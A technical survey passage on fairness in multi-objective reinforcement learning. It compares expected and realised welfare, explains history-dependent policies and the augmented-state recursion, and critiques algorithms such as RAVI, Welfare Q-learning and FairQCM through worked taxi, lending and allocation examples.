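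The two objectives are sometimes confused in the fairness literature. In their work on policy alignment, Siddique and colleagues state their goal as the welfare of expected returns, but their theorem on why a policy should track accumulated rewards concerns the expected welfare of realised totals. The theorem is sound for that objective, but for their stated goal, a policy that knows the state and the number of steps left would be enough.

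*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) makes a related claim, that history-dependent policies improve the generalised Gini welfare of expected returns. Its proposition shows only that the best history-dependent policy is at least as good as the best stationary one, which is true of any class that contains the stationary policies. In the paper's example, the totals so far are (10, 0), and the last action gives either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With weights of 0.8 on the smaller reward and 0.2 on the larger, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2 if past rewards are ignored. When they are included, (0, 10) is better, with a score of 10 against 7. The example shows that the designer must count past rewards when choosing a policy, but not that the policy must observe them. If the totals are always (10, 0) at that point, a stationary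 policy that always takes the action giving (0, 10) is optimal.

### Taking turns when randomising is not allowed

A stationary policy can match any expected returns only if it may randomise. If it may not, time can do some of the same work. Take a process with a single state and two actions, which pay (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let $\gamma = 0.9$. Repeating one action for ever gives (10, 0) or (0, 10), so the best deterministic stationary policy has Nash welfare 0. Tossing a fair coin at every step gives expected returns of (5, 5) and Nash welfare 5. Alternating gives

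$$\left( \frac{1}{1 - 0.81},\ \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.81} \right) \approx (5.26,\ 4.74),$$

with Nash welfare of about 4.99. The small shortfall arises because whoever goes first receives slightly more after discounting. An irregular timetable can remove it, and for any discount factor of at least one half some sequence of turns splits the total exactly. With stronger discounting no sequence can. At $\gamma = 0.4$ the total is about 1.67, and the first turn alone is worth 1. The best split is then about (1, 0.67), for a Nash welfare of 0.82, while a coin gives 0.83.

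The ranking at $\gamma = 0.9$ reverses if we score realised returns. Alternating still scores 4.99 because it involves no chance, but the coin scores only about 4.86 because an uneven run of early tosses has a lasting effect on the discounted totals.

Alternation can even be better for everyone. Roijers and colleagues give an example adapted from White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982), a one-state process whose actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Among the deterministic stationary policies, none is better than another for both parties. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the (1, 1) action yields a discounted total of (10, 10). Alternating between the other two yields about (15.8, 14.2), which both parties prefer, as they would with any discount factor above one half. White proved that a deterministic policy that varies with time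 can be better for every party than a deterministic stationary policy, even one that no other deterministic stationary policy beats. A designer who cannot randomise, for instance because doctors would not accept it, should therefore consider a rota before settling for a fixed rule.

### When a single run counts

The $n$-party example is one carefully chosen case, but research on exploration shows how general the pattern is. Mirco Mutti and coauthors score a run by a function of the fraction of time it spends in each state. Undiscounted welfare has this form if every state has its own reward vector, because each party's total is then a weighted sum of those fractions.

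Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, score each run by the entropy of its state visits, which is highest when the run spends equal time in every state. In their example, an agent starts between two rooms with just enough steps to visit both. A stationary policy that picks a room by coin toss whenever the agent is in the middle covers the rooms evenly on average, but in half of all runs it explores the same room twice. An agent that remembers which room it visited first can go to the other one next, so it covers both in every run.

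When a policy is scored by the entropy of its state visits, history adds nothing if the score applies to expected visit frequencies. If the score applies to the visits in one run, some deterministic policy that depends on history is always optimal, whereas policies without memory generally score lower. The proof treats every possible history as a separate state and gives the run's whole score as a reward at the end. This produces an ordinary decision process with a single reward, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result from entropy to concave functions in general, including the geometric mean, the minimum and the generalised Gini function.

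The 2023 paper adds that the best policy without memory has to randomise, and that it loses by doing so. This can be true of stationary policies, but a policy that may use the date has no need to randomise. In the household, buying cake every week scores 4 on realised returns, tossing a coin every week scores 4.5, and following a timetable scores 5. A run passes through a given state on a given date at most once, so with the rest of the policy fixed, the expected score is linear in the probabilities chosen there. Putting all the probability on the best action is then at least as good as spreading it. In the $n$-party example, always leaving out the same party scores $1/n$, the same as choosing at random. The loss comes from missing information, which randomising can at best partly make up for.

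Mutti and colleagues also prove that finding the optimal history-dependent policy is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Finding a good policy can be hard even when the optimal policy needs no memory. Fan and colleagues describe a process in which an agent sees indivisible items one at a time and gives each to one party. The state identifies the current item, and each item appears once, so a deterministic stationary policy can carry out the best allocation. Yet unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a policy whose Nash welfare is arbitrarily close to the best.

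The 2023 paper also covers the case where the score applies to the average over a handful of runs. If the runs follow one another, they amount to one longer run, and the best policy depends on what happened in the earlier ones. The same is true of parallel runs that share information. If parallel runs use the same policy and cannot share information, randomising can help. Suppose two copies of the household's assistant each buy one dessert on the same day. If both follow the same deterministic rule, they buy the same dessert and the household's Nash welfare is 4. If each tosses its own coin, they buy different desserts half the time, and the expected welfare is 4.5.

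### Many runs and long-run averages

The gap between realised and expected returns narrows as chance evens out, and this can happen across many runs or within a single long one. For many runs, Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, bound the cost of optimising for expected visit frequencies when the score will apply to the average of $n$ actual runs. If a small change in the frequencies can change the score by at most $L$ times as much, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the loss is no greater than

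$$4LT \sqrt{\frac{2S \log(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $T$ is the length of a run and $S$ is the number of states. The loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. As a practical guarantee the bound is weak. With three states, ten steps, $L = 1$ and 95 per cent confidence, it falls below 1 only after about 64,000 runs, even though a score such as the smallest visit fraction can never exceed one third. The condition on $L$ also excludes Nash welfare near zero, where the geometric mean changes arbitrarily fast.

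Within one run, the current state can be enough when the horizon is infinite and each party's return is its average reward per step. Mutti and colleagues remark that the difference between the two objectives "fades away" in infinite-horizon problems, citing work by Wang Chi Cheung. This follows from the law of large numbers. If a stationary policy always ends up circulating through the same group of states, wherever it starts, the average rewards in almost every run converge to the same vector, which is also the limit of the expected averages. If the welfare function is continuous, both objectives then give the same score. Memory of past rewards also loses its value, since what anyone received in the first thousand steps has no effect on an infinite average.

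The condition about circulating matters. Suppose the robot taxi starts in neighbourhood A or B with equal probability and never leaves. The expected averages are (0.5, 0.5), so their Nash welfare is 0.5. But the realised averages are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), however long the run lasts, so their expected Nash welfare is 0.

A taxi that crosses with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step avoids this. It spends half its time in each neighbourhood, and since crossings earn nothing, both receive an average of $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each gets 0.495, in almost every run as well as in expectation. A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the averages closer to 0.5, but no stationary policy gives both neighbourhoods exactly 0.5, because at $\varepsilon = 0$ the taxi never moves. A timetable can reach 0.5 by making each pair of stays longer than the last, so that crossings take up a vanishing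 share of the time. This is consistent with Cheung's finding, as reported by Mutti and colleagues, that stationary policies are in general suboptimal in this setting. Here, a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes the timetable's advantage as small as one likes, and the timetable also makes each neighbourhood wait longer and longer for the taxi to return, which the long-run average does not reflect.

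## Adding the accumulated reward vector to the state

When the best action depends on past rewards, a planner can still work backwards from the deadline, as Bellman did, if it adds a record of those rewards to the state. Peng and colleagues prove that, for the expected welfare of realised returns, a policy based only on the current state, the accumulated reward vector and the number of steps remaining can do as well as one that uses the whole history. These three items form an augmented state.

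### The extended Bellman recursion

Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps, $t$ of them remain, and the parties have accumulated the vector $\mathbf{R}$. Let $\mathbf{F}$ be the rewards still to come, discounted from now. Since $T-t$ steps have already passed, the run will end with welfare

$$W\bigl(\mathbf{R} + \gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbf{F}\bigr).$$

By the Markov assumption, the distribution of $\mathbf{F}$ depends only on the current state and the plan for the remaining steps. If two histories end in the same state with the same reward totals and the same time left, any plan therefore works equally well after either one, so the policy need not depend on the order in which the rewards arrived.

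Let $V(s, \mathbf{R}, t)$ be the highest expected welfare that any policy can reach from such a point. With no steps left, nothing can change the totals, so

$$V(s, \mathbf{R}, 0) = W(\mathbf{R}).$$

With $t$ steps left, an action $a$ adds its reward to the totals, moves the process to a new state $s'$ and leaves $t-1$ steps. The policy can choose its continuation separately for each $s'$, so it should choose the best one each time. This gives

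$$V(s, \mathbf{R}, t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V\bigl(s',\ \mathbf{R} + \gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbf{r}(s,a),\ t-1\bigr).$$

Induction on $t$ extends the argument to any horizon. Choosing an action at random can't do better than choosing the best action, because the value of a random choice is an average of the actions' values.

The ordinary Bellman recursion adds each reward to the value when it arrives. Here, the recursion adds each reward to the accumulated reward vector and applies the welfare function $W$ only at the end. If $W$ is a weighted sum, past rewards contribute the same amount whatever the policy does next, so they don't affect the comparison between actions, and the recursion reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation.

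The recursion above assumes that the state and action determine the reward. If rewards are random, the planner has to average over the possible rewards as well as the next states, and it can't replace a random reward with its mean. A reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability has the same mean as a guaranteed reward of 2, but can give a different expected welfare.

### Why the policy also needs the time left

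Suppose the robot taxi is in neighbourhood A with totals of (1, 0). If four steps remain, it should serve a second ride in A, cross, and serve two in B, which gives (2, 2). If two steps remain, it has to cross immediately to reach (1, 1). A breakdown of unpredictable length after the first ride could lead to either situation, and the taxi's location and totals would be the same in both.

Discounting is a second reason. The totals are discounted back to the start of the run, so a late ride adds less to them than an early one. The recursion applies this discount through the factor $\gamma^{T-t}$.

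In an appendix, Peng and colleagues make the stronger claim that a policy ignoring the time left may achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best welfare. Their example does not establish this. It uses the function $x_1 + x_2^2$ and a choice between rewards of $(\varepsilon, R)$ and $(2\varepsilon, 0)$, where $R$ is large. The first option is better early on and the second can be better late. But the first option always gives the first party half as much as the second option does, and never gives the second party less, so always choosing it achieves at least half of the best welfare. The function also favours concentrating rewards on the second party, so the example has little to do with fairness. It does show that the best action can change with time alone.

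If the process has no deadline, the planner can impose one. With discounting, rewards far in the future barely change the totals, and Peng and colleagues show that it is enough to plan for

$$T \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\delta\,(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

steps, where $d$ is the number of parties and $\delta$ is a change in the totals small enough to ignore. With two parties, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.5$, this is about 565 steps.

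### The taxi problem, solved backwards

The three-step taxi problem is small enough to solve by hand. At each step the taxi either serves a ride where it is or crosses, so it has eight possible action sequences. Only the three totals compared earlier, (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), are worth considering.

The table shows the recursion for Nash welfare, written as a geometric mean. The planner first fills in the rows with one step left, then uses their values to compute the rows above them.

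| Steps left | Taxi in | Totals so far | Value of a ride | Value of crossing | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | Ride |
| 2 | A | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | Cross |
| 2 | B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 1 | A | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 1 | B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | Ride |
| 1 | B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 1 | A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Either |

With one step left in B and totals of (1, 0), a ride brings the totals to (1, 1), for a welfare of 1. Crossing to B is therefore the best action one step earlier, and a ride in A is the best first action. A planner that counted only future rewards could not find this plan, because after the first ride every possible future leaves one neighbourhood with no further rides and so would score 0.

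No weighted sum selects (1, 1), because the balanced plan always scores 1 while the better of the other two plans scores at least 1.2. When the designer lowers the weight on A below 0.4, the taxi switches from serving only A to serving only B. Fan and colleagues describe the same problem at a delivery company, where engineers raise the weights on neglected districts and then find that the system neglects others.

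### Paying out the increase in welfare

The same problem can be written so that every step has a reward of its own. If $k$ steps have passed, let the action earn the amount by which it raises welfare:

$$\tilde r = W\bigl(\mathbf{R} + \gamma^{k}\,\mathbf{r}(s,a)\bigr) - W(\mathbf{R}).$$

When we add these amounts over a run, the intermediate values of $W$ cancel, leaving $W(\mathbf{G}) - W(\mathbf{0})$. The second term is the same for every policy, so maximising the expected sum maximises the expected welfare of realised returns. Siddique and colleagues prove this for the generalised Gini function without discounting, and extend it to discounted rewards by storing the current discount, $\gamma^k$, with the totals.

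In Ana and Ben's household, buying cake in the first week raises Nash welfare from 0 to 2. In the second week, lemon tart would bring the totals to (5, 5) and raise welfare by 3, while more cake would bring them to (8, 2) and raise it by 2. If the reward is this increase, tart earns more because the reward depends on the totals from the first week. If the reward is each week's welfare on its own, both desserts earn 2.

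This form has a practical benefit. The augmented process has a single reward that adds up over time, so any standard method for an ordinary decision process can solve it. But the designer has to avoid a few mistakes:

- Choosing the largest immediate increase is not enough. The taxi's first ride and its crossing both pay 0, and the whole reward of 1 arrives with the ride in B.
- The planner must add the increases without discounting them again, even if the original rewards are discounted. A second discount would give extra credit for welfare that is high early in the run, which is a different objective.
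- The sum of logarithms does not work when totals start at zero, because its starting value is minus infinity. The geometric mean avoids this problem.

### Rounding the totals

The recursion needs a value for every combination of state, totals and time left. If rewards are not discounted and each party earns 0 or 1 at every step, each total is a whole number between 0 and $T$. With two parties and 100 steps, there are about 10,000 possible pairs of totals.

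Discounting removes this advantage because the order of the rewards affects the totals. If a process gives 1 to one of two parties at each step and $\gamma = 0.9$, every sequence leads to a different pair of totals, so there are more than a million pairs after 20 steps. Storing exact totals would then save nothing over storing histories.

Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), the algorithm of Peng and colleagues, deals with this by rounding. It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and after each step rounds every party's total down to a multiple of a grid width $\alpha$. It then applies the recursion to the rounded totals, starting with no steps left and working up to $T$ steps left. When the policy runs, it uses totals rounded in the same way.

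The authors give the running time as

$$O\!\left(|S|^2\,|A|\,\Bigl(\frac{T}{\alpha}\Bigr)^{d}\right),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The last factor counts the points on the grid, and the others cover the states, the actions and the possible next states. A direct count adds a factor of roughly $T/(d+1)$, because the algorithm needs a separate table for each number of steps left. Either way, the time grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of parties.

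How fine the grid has to be depends on how sharply welfare responds to small changes. The guarantee requires $W$ to be uniformly continuous. For any error $\varepsilon$, there must be a distance $\delta$ such that two return vectors whose differences add up to less than $\delta$ always have welfare within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Peng and colleagues prove that with

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta}{T d}$$

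the algorithm finds a policy whose expected welfare is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best.

Each rounding lowers a party's recorded total by less than $\alpha$. Over $T$ steps and $d$ parties, the recorded totals fall short of the true ones by less than $Td\alpha = \delta$, so rounding lowers the welfare of any run by less than $\varepsilon$. The truly optimal policy therefore scores within $\varepsilon$ of its real value in the rounded problem, and RAVI's policy scores at least as well there. Because the true totals are at least as high as the recorded ones, the real welfare of RAVI's policy is no lower than its score in the rounded problem.

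The minimum satisfies the condition easily, because it never changes by more than the largest change in any return. The geometric mean needs a smaller $\delta$ because it rises steeply from zero. If one party has 100 and the other has nothing, giving the second party 0.01 raises Nash welfare from 0 to 1. With two parties, 100 steps and an allowed error of 1, $\delta$ can therefore be no larger than 0.01, which makes $\alpha$ at most 0.00005. The sum of logarithms does not satisfy the condition, because it falls without limit as a return approaches zero.

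Peng and colleagues suggest a smoother substitute, the sum of $\ln(x_i + 1)$. For two parties, 100 steps and an error of 1, the guarantee then requires a grid width of 0.0025, or 1.6 billion grid points. With five parties, the same formula gives about $10^{27}$ points.

Smoothing also changes the planner's objective. In the taxi example, adding 1 to each return removes the preference for balance, because the totals (3, 0) and (1, 1) now tie at $4 \times 1 = 2 \times 2$. Adding a much smaller number preserves the preference but makes the function steep again near zero. The experiments use $10^{-8}$, which makes the slope at zero 100 million, too steep for the general guarantee to be useful in practice.

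### The taxi experiments

Peng and colleagues tested RAVI on a larger taxi problem, a 15 by 15 grid on which the taxi has 100 steps to deliver passengers. Passengers wait in two to five queues, each with its own pick-up and drop-off points, and each queue counts as a party. The taxi carries one passenger at a time. The team ran each method from ten random starting points, without discounting and with a grid width of 1.

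The experiments compared RAVI with four other methods. The first maximised an equally weighted sum of the parties' rewards. The second and third found a good policy for each party separately and followed each policy for an equal share of the 100 steps. The second learned its policies by trial and error, while the third calculated them from a model of the environment. The fourth, Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-learning, learns without a model and also takes past rewards into account.

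| Parties | Nash, RAVI | Nash, best rival | Egalitarian, RAVI | Egalitarian, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 (equal shares, model) | 3.00 | 4.07 (equal shares, model) |
| 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 (equal shares, model) | 2.00 | 2.03 (equal shares, learned) |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 (Welfare Q-learning) | 1.70 | 0.63 (equal shares, model) |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 (Welfare Q-learning) | 1.70 | 0 (all four) |

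RAVI had the highest average Nash welfare for every number of parties, and with five it scored nearly twice as much as the next best method. The weighted sum scored 0 on both measures in every case because it always left some queue with no deliveries. Dividing the time into equal shares worked fairly well with two or three parties but scored 0 with five. The paper's explanation is that the shares have a fixed length, regardless of how long each queue's journeys are.

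These results support planning with accumulated rewards, but they provide little evidence about the value of remembering them during a run. Nothing in the environment is random once the taxi starts, so a fixed sequence of actions could achieve the same scores as RAVI's policy. The paper acknowledges that the algorithm still needs to be tested in stochastic environments.

The egalitarian scores for two and three parties are puzzling, because no other method should beat RAVI there. Each delivery counts as 1 and there is no discounting, so a grid width of 1 causes no rounding error and the recursion should find the exact optimum. Peng and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but their other results show that an egalitarian score higher than 3.00 was possible. When RAVI maximised the power mean with $p = -10$ for two parties, it scored 5.28 in all ten runs. That power mean is never more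 than about 7 per cent above the smaller of two returns, so the worse-off queue must have received at least five deliveries.

The running times suggest that RAVI covered only part of the possible range of totals, and a smaller part for some welfare functions than for others. By the formula, going from two parties to five should multiply the work by a million, but the time for Nash welfare rose only from 0.03 hours to 1.46. The formula is also the same for every welfare function, yet with five parties RAVI took 0.28 hours for egalitarian welfare and 118.63 hours for the power mean with $p = 0.9$. A ceiling of three deliveries per queue would explain why the egalitarian score was exactly 3.00 in every run. If there was such a ceiling, the rival's higher score comes from a setting in the experiment, not a fault in the recursion.

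The same explanation would fit another odd result. With three parties and $p = 0.001$, which makes the objective almost the same as Nash welfare, RAVI scored 3.31 and a competing method scored 3.46, but RAVI scored 5.00 when it maximised Nash welfare directly.

Coarsening the grid to a width of 1.5 lowered RAVI's Nash welfare from 7.56 to 7.08 for two parties and from 2.31 to 2.03 for five. At widths of 2 or more, it was always 0 because rounding erased every delivery from the record. Rounding down would already have done this at 1.5, so the program probably rounded to the nearest multiple of the width. In tests with a discount factor of 0.999, RAVI often beat the methods it was compared with at widths between 0.4 and 1.2, hundreds of times coarser than the guarantee requires. Its scores did not fall steadily as the grid became coarser, so a designer would have to test several widths.

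### Why many parties make the problem hard

A better algorithm could reduce the running time, but probably not enough to handle any number of parties. Fan and colleagues prove this for Nash welfare, using the earlier process in which an agent gives out indivisible items one at a time.

Suppose there are $m$ items and $n$ people, and person $i$ values item $j$ at $u_{ij}$. The aim is to give each item to one person so as to maximize the Nash welfare of the people's total values. In the decision process, the agent assigns the items one at a time, with $n$ actions for each item, one for each person who could receive it. Giving item $j$ to person $i$ earns that person $u_{ij}$ and everyone else 0.

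A run of this process allocates all the items, and the return vector lists what each person's items are worth to them. The Nash welfare of the run therefore equals that of the allocation. An algorithm that found a nearly optimal policy would also find a nearly optimal allocation.

Earlier work had shown that the allocation problem is APX-hard, which means that for some constant factor greater than 1, no efficient algorithm can always get within that factor of the best allocation unless P = NP. The same limit therefore applies to finding policies. The process used in the proof is deterministic and has only one state for each item, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to balance the totals.

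Finding the exact optimum is hard even with two people who value every item the same. The total value is the same however the items are divided, so Nash welfare is highest when the two shares are as equal as possible. Items worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 split evenly into 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4, but deciding whether a list of numbers has such a split is NP-hard in general.

Tracking totals instead of full allocations greatly reduces the number of cases. With 50 items, each worth a whole number from 1 to 10, there are about $10^{15}$ ways to divide them between two people. But the first person's total is always between 0 and 500, and it determines the second person's, so the planner needs to consider at most 501 cases after each item. If the values have many digits, rounding them keeps the number of cases small but introduces a small error.

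With ten people, the table could need $501^9$ entries, or about $2 \times 10^{24}$. RAVI's guarantee is compatible with the hardness proof because its running time is polynomial in the number of states, the horizon and the fineness of the grid only when the number of people is fixed. The proof covers problems in which the number of people can grow with the number of items, and RAVI's running time grows exponentially with the number of people. The two results also measure error differently, since RAVI guarantees welfare within a fixed amount of the best possible and the hardness result concerns a ratio.

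Fan and colleagues note that the difficulty disappears if the designer applies Nash welfare to expected returns. Randomising effectively makes the items divisible, because a person who receives an item with probability 0.3 has an expected gain of 0.3 times its value. The planner can adjust these probabilities smoothly instead of searching through allocations of whole items.

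## Learning policies that take past rewards into account

Planning backwards from a deadline requires knowing the probability of every possible move between states. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries actions, observes the rewards and next states, and adjusts its estimates of how good each action is. It usually picks the action that looks best, but sometimes picks one at random to keep learning about the others.

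For every state $s$ and action $a$, the classic method, Q-learning, stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step, the agent moves this estimate a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With several parties and a nonlinear welfare function, the designer has to decide where past rewards enter this procedure.

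### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues leave past rewards out of the table and use them only to choose actions. Their algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, stores a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a)$ with one estimate of future reward per party. If the parties have accumulated $\mathbf{R}$ after $c$ steps, the agent chooses the action that maximises

$$W\bigl(\mathbf{R} + \gamma^{c}\,\mathbf{Q}(s,a)\bigr),$$

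apart from occasional random choices. After moving to $s'$, it updates the table with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{Q}(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[\mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{Q}(s,a)\bigr], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} W\bigl(\gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a')\bigr).$$

The update picks $a^*$ by the welfare of future rewards alone, so the stored estimates describe an agent that ignores past rewards after its next action. The real agent continues to take them into account, and this mismatch can lead it to a worse outcome. Suppose one action gives two parties (3, 3) and ends the run. Another gives (4, 0) and leads to a second choice, between (1, 1) and (0, 4). The best plan reaches (4, 4). But (1, 1) alone has higher Nash welfare than (0, 4), so the table values the second route at (4, 0) + (1, 1) = (5, 1). That has a Nash welfare of about 2.24, so the agent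 takes the (3, 3). If a random choice put it on the second route, it would correctly pick (0, 4), but the table could not record that success.

The table also causes a problem when outcomes are random, because it stores averages. It records a fair coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) as (0.5, 0.5), so the agent prefers the toss to a certain (0.49, 0.49), even though the objective is the welfare of realised returns.

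Fan and colleagues also state a theorem that the table always converges. Their proof relies on the update being a contraction, meaning it always brings two different tables closer together. The update is not a contraction for nonlinear welfare, because a tiny change in the estimates can switch $a^*$ from an action worth (4, 1) to one worth (1, 4).

The theorem itself fails in the one-state process whose two actions give rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), with $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose the table settled with the first action as the better one. Its value would be (10, 0), and the second action's would be (0, 1) + 0.9 × (10, 0) = (9, 1). The second action would then have the higher Nash welfare, 3 against 0, contradicting the assumption. The same argument rules out a table that settles with the second action as the better one, so no table is stable. With a small learning rate the estimates stay near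 a tie, so the practical harm may be slight. Convergence holds if a run can never return to an earlier state and no two actions tie.

The 2023 experiments averaged results over 50 runs in two grid worlds. In one, a taxi served several pairs of pick-up and drop-off points. In the other, an agent gathered gold, gems and swords that appeared and vanished at random. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare in both. In the taxi world, it also earned more total reward than a stationary version that used the same table but ignored past rewards when choosing actions. This comparison shows that considering past rewards helps when choosing actions from this table, but it does not measure how far the best stationary policy falls short.

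In the taxi world, alternating between policies that each served one pair of points came close when each policy ran for 227 steps, the best duration found by a search. Alternating did worse on Nash welfare in the gathering world, where it passed by nearby resources of the wrong type. Learning also slowed as the number of parties grew.

### Reusing experience under imagined memories

Adding the accumulated totals to the state removes the mismatch, but it gives the agent far more cases to learn about. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using each experience many times. Its algorithm, FairQCM, stores one number for each combination of state, memory and action. The memory is any record the agent can update by a known rule, such as a count of what each party has received.

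Suppose an agent serving doughnuts to five customers has given them (3, 2, 2, 2, 2) so far, and it gives the next one to the first customer. The totals do not affect whether that customer is at the counter or who turns up next, so the agent can work out what would have happened with other totals, such as (5, 3, 4, 3, 4). It applies the ordinary Q-learning update to the real experience and to each imagined one.

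The agent must choose the imagined totals before it sees the outcome. If it imagined extra cases only after winning a lottery, it would overestimate the chance of winning. With this precaution, Alamdari and colleagues prove that the table converges to an optimal policy, provided the memory has finitely many values and the agent keeps trying every action in every combination of state and memory. The objective sums the welfare of the running totals at every step, discounting later steps, so it rewards early balance as well as balance at the end.

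In the doughnut experiment, each of the five customers was at the counter with probability 0.8 at every one of 100 steps. The server gave each new doughnut to one customer and wasted it if that customer was absent. The reward was the sum of $\ln(x_i + 1)$ over the customers' totals $x_i$ if the customer was present, and zero if the doughnut was wasted. There are about 97 million possible sets of totals, and training lasted only 100,000 steps, so the team replaced the table with a neural network, which the convergence theorem does not cover. The team also generated up to 32 imagined steps from each real one.

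FairQCM scored higher than agents that stored the same totals without generating hypothetical cases, stored only the differences between customers, or used a recurrent network to summarise the past. Part of this advantage may come from extra computation, since each of its training updates processed 2,048 experiences, compared with 64 for the agent that stored the same totals.

The experiment is less informative about the value of memory. Without discounting, a server with no memory who picks at random among the customers at the counter would score about 98 per cent as much as one who takes perfect turns, because random choices even out and the logarithm barely penalises the remaining inequality. The experiment's random baseline selects customers whether or not they are present, so it wastes a fifth of the doughnuts and does not show how well such a server would do.

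Balance matters much more in the lending experiment. A bank granted one loan per step for 40 steps to four applicants, two from each of two groups. Applicants in one group started with a 0.5 chance of repaying and those in the other with 0.9. These chances rose by 0.1 after each repayment and fell by 0.1 after each default. At each step, the bank received a penalty equal to the current difference between the two groups' loan counts, and it faced a large penalty if it ended with a profit margin below 10 per cent. FairQCM again had the best fairness score, and all the methods met the profit target.

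If we ignore profit and missing applicants, picking a group by coin toss gives a total penalty of about 137 over the 40 steps, and strict alternation gives 20. But the bank can also alternate by following a fixed schedule, which requires no record of past loans. Both members of a group are absent only one time in a hundred, so the bank would need to know the current step much more than its past loans.

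### Learning with the generalised Gini function

Research on the generalised Gini function has mostly used neural networks from the start. In 2020, Umer Siddique, Paul Weng and Matthieu Zimmer adapted several standard algorithms to it, with fixed weights. In later work on Pareto-optimal policies, first published in 2025, Siddique and colleagues train one network for many weightings, so that users can choose a weighting after training. The network takes the state and the weights as input and estimates a vector of future rewards for each action. A history-dependent version also takes the accumulated rewards as input, and a further version randomises its actions.

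The theory uses the fact that the generalised Gini function is piecewise linear. For two parties with weights 0.8 and 0.2, it is the smaller of two weighted sums:

$$W(x_1,x_2) = \min\{0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2,\; 0.2x_1 + 0.8x_2\}.$$

Siddique and colleagues infer that some policy is optimal for both a weighted sum and this function. Their proof gives a suitable policy for each ordering of the parties, but does not show that the same policy works for all orderings. The result still holds for expected returns if policies may randomise, because the achievable expected returns then form a convex set.

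In the three-step taxi problem, (1, 1) is the best deterministic plan under these Gini weights, but no weighted sum selects it. Randomising, by choosing the (3, 0) plan with probability 0.4 and the (0, 2) plan otherwise, raises each neighbourhood's expected return from 1 to 1.2. This mixture is optimal for the weighted sum with weights 0.4 and 0.6, but so are both of the lopsided plans it combines, so finding the right weights does not by itself produce a fair policy. If the designer cares about realised returns, the balanced plan is much better, scoring 1 against the mixture's expected score of 0.48.

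Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, also find that policies that maximise the welfare of expected returns are randomised and depend on the starting state. Whether an action is a mistake then depends on the rest of the policy, so it is hard to carry over standard guarantees on the number of mistakes a learner makes.

As printed, the update for the history-dependent version gives the accumulated rewards to the network but still picks the next action by the welfare of future rewards alone. In the paper's example with accumulated rewards of (10, 0), this rule wrongly picks (5, 5) over (0, 10). To choose correctly, it would have to add the accumulated rewards to its estimates of future rewards before applying the welfare function.

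Siddique and colleagues tested the three versions on a model of sea otters and the abalone they eat, a 5 by 5 grid with three resources, and an online shop that advertises seven products. The randomised, history-dependent version had the highest welfare in all three environments. The table shows another measure, the hypervolume, which increases when a set of policies offers better outcomes or covers a wider range of them. The units differ between columns.

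| Version | Otters and abalone | Resource grid | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| History-dependent | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| History-dependent and randomised | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

Adding past rewards raised the hypervolume by about 5 per cent in the first environment and 20 per cent in the second, the resource grid. The differences in advertising are far smaller than the reported spread of about 2.4 between runs. The 20 per cent gain is also hard to attribute to memory, because the grid's ordinary state already includes a count of each resource the agent has collected, so the supposedly stationary version had almost the same information.

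### Adjusting a trained policy without retraining it

Retraining may be too expensive for an organisation whose existing policy maximises total reward. In August 2026, Siddique and colleagues published a way to correct such a policy while it runs. The original policy $\pi$ stays fixed, and a second, smaller network estimates how much each action will raise welfare, given the state and the accumulated rewards. The corrected policy is

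$$\pi'(a \mid s, \mathbf{R}) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\bigl(\lambda\, \tilde{Q}(s,\mathbf{R},a)\bigr),$$

where $\tilde{Q}$ is the estimated gain in welfare and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose Ana and Ben have totals of 4 and 1 for the last week, and under the original policy the assistant buys cake or tart with equal probability. Cake would raise Nash welfare by 2 and tart by 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the odds on tart become $e^{3-2}$ to 1, so the assistant buys it about 73 per cent of the time.

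To train the second network, the team runs the original policy with some random actions mixed in and labels each step with the increase in welfare it produced. The environment must provide each party's reward separately, but the original policy needs no further training.

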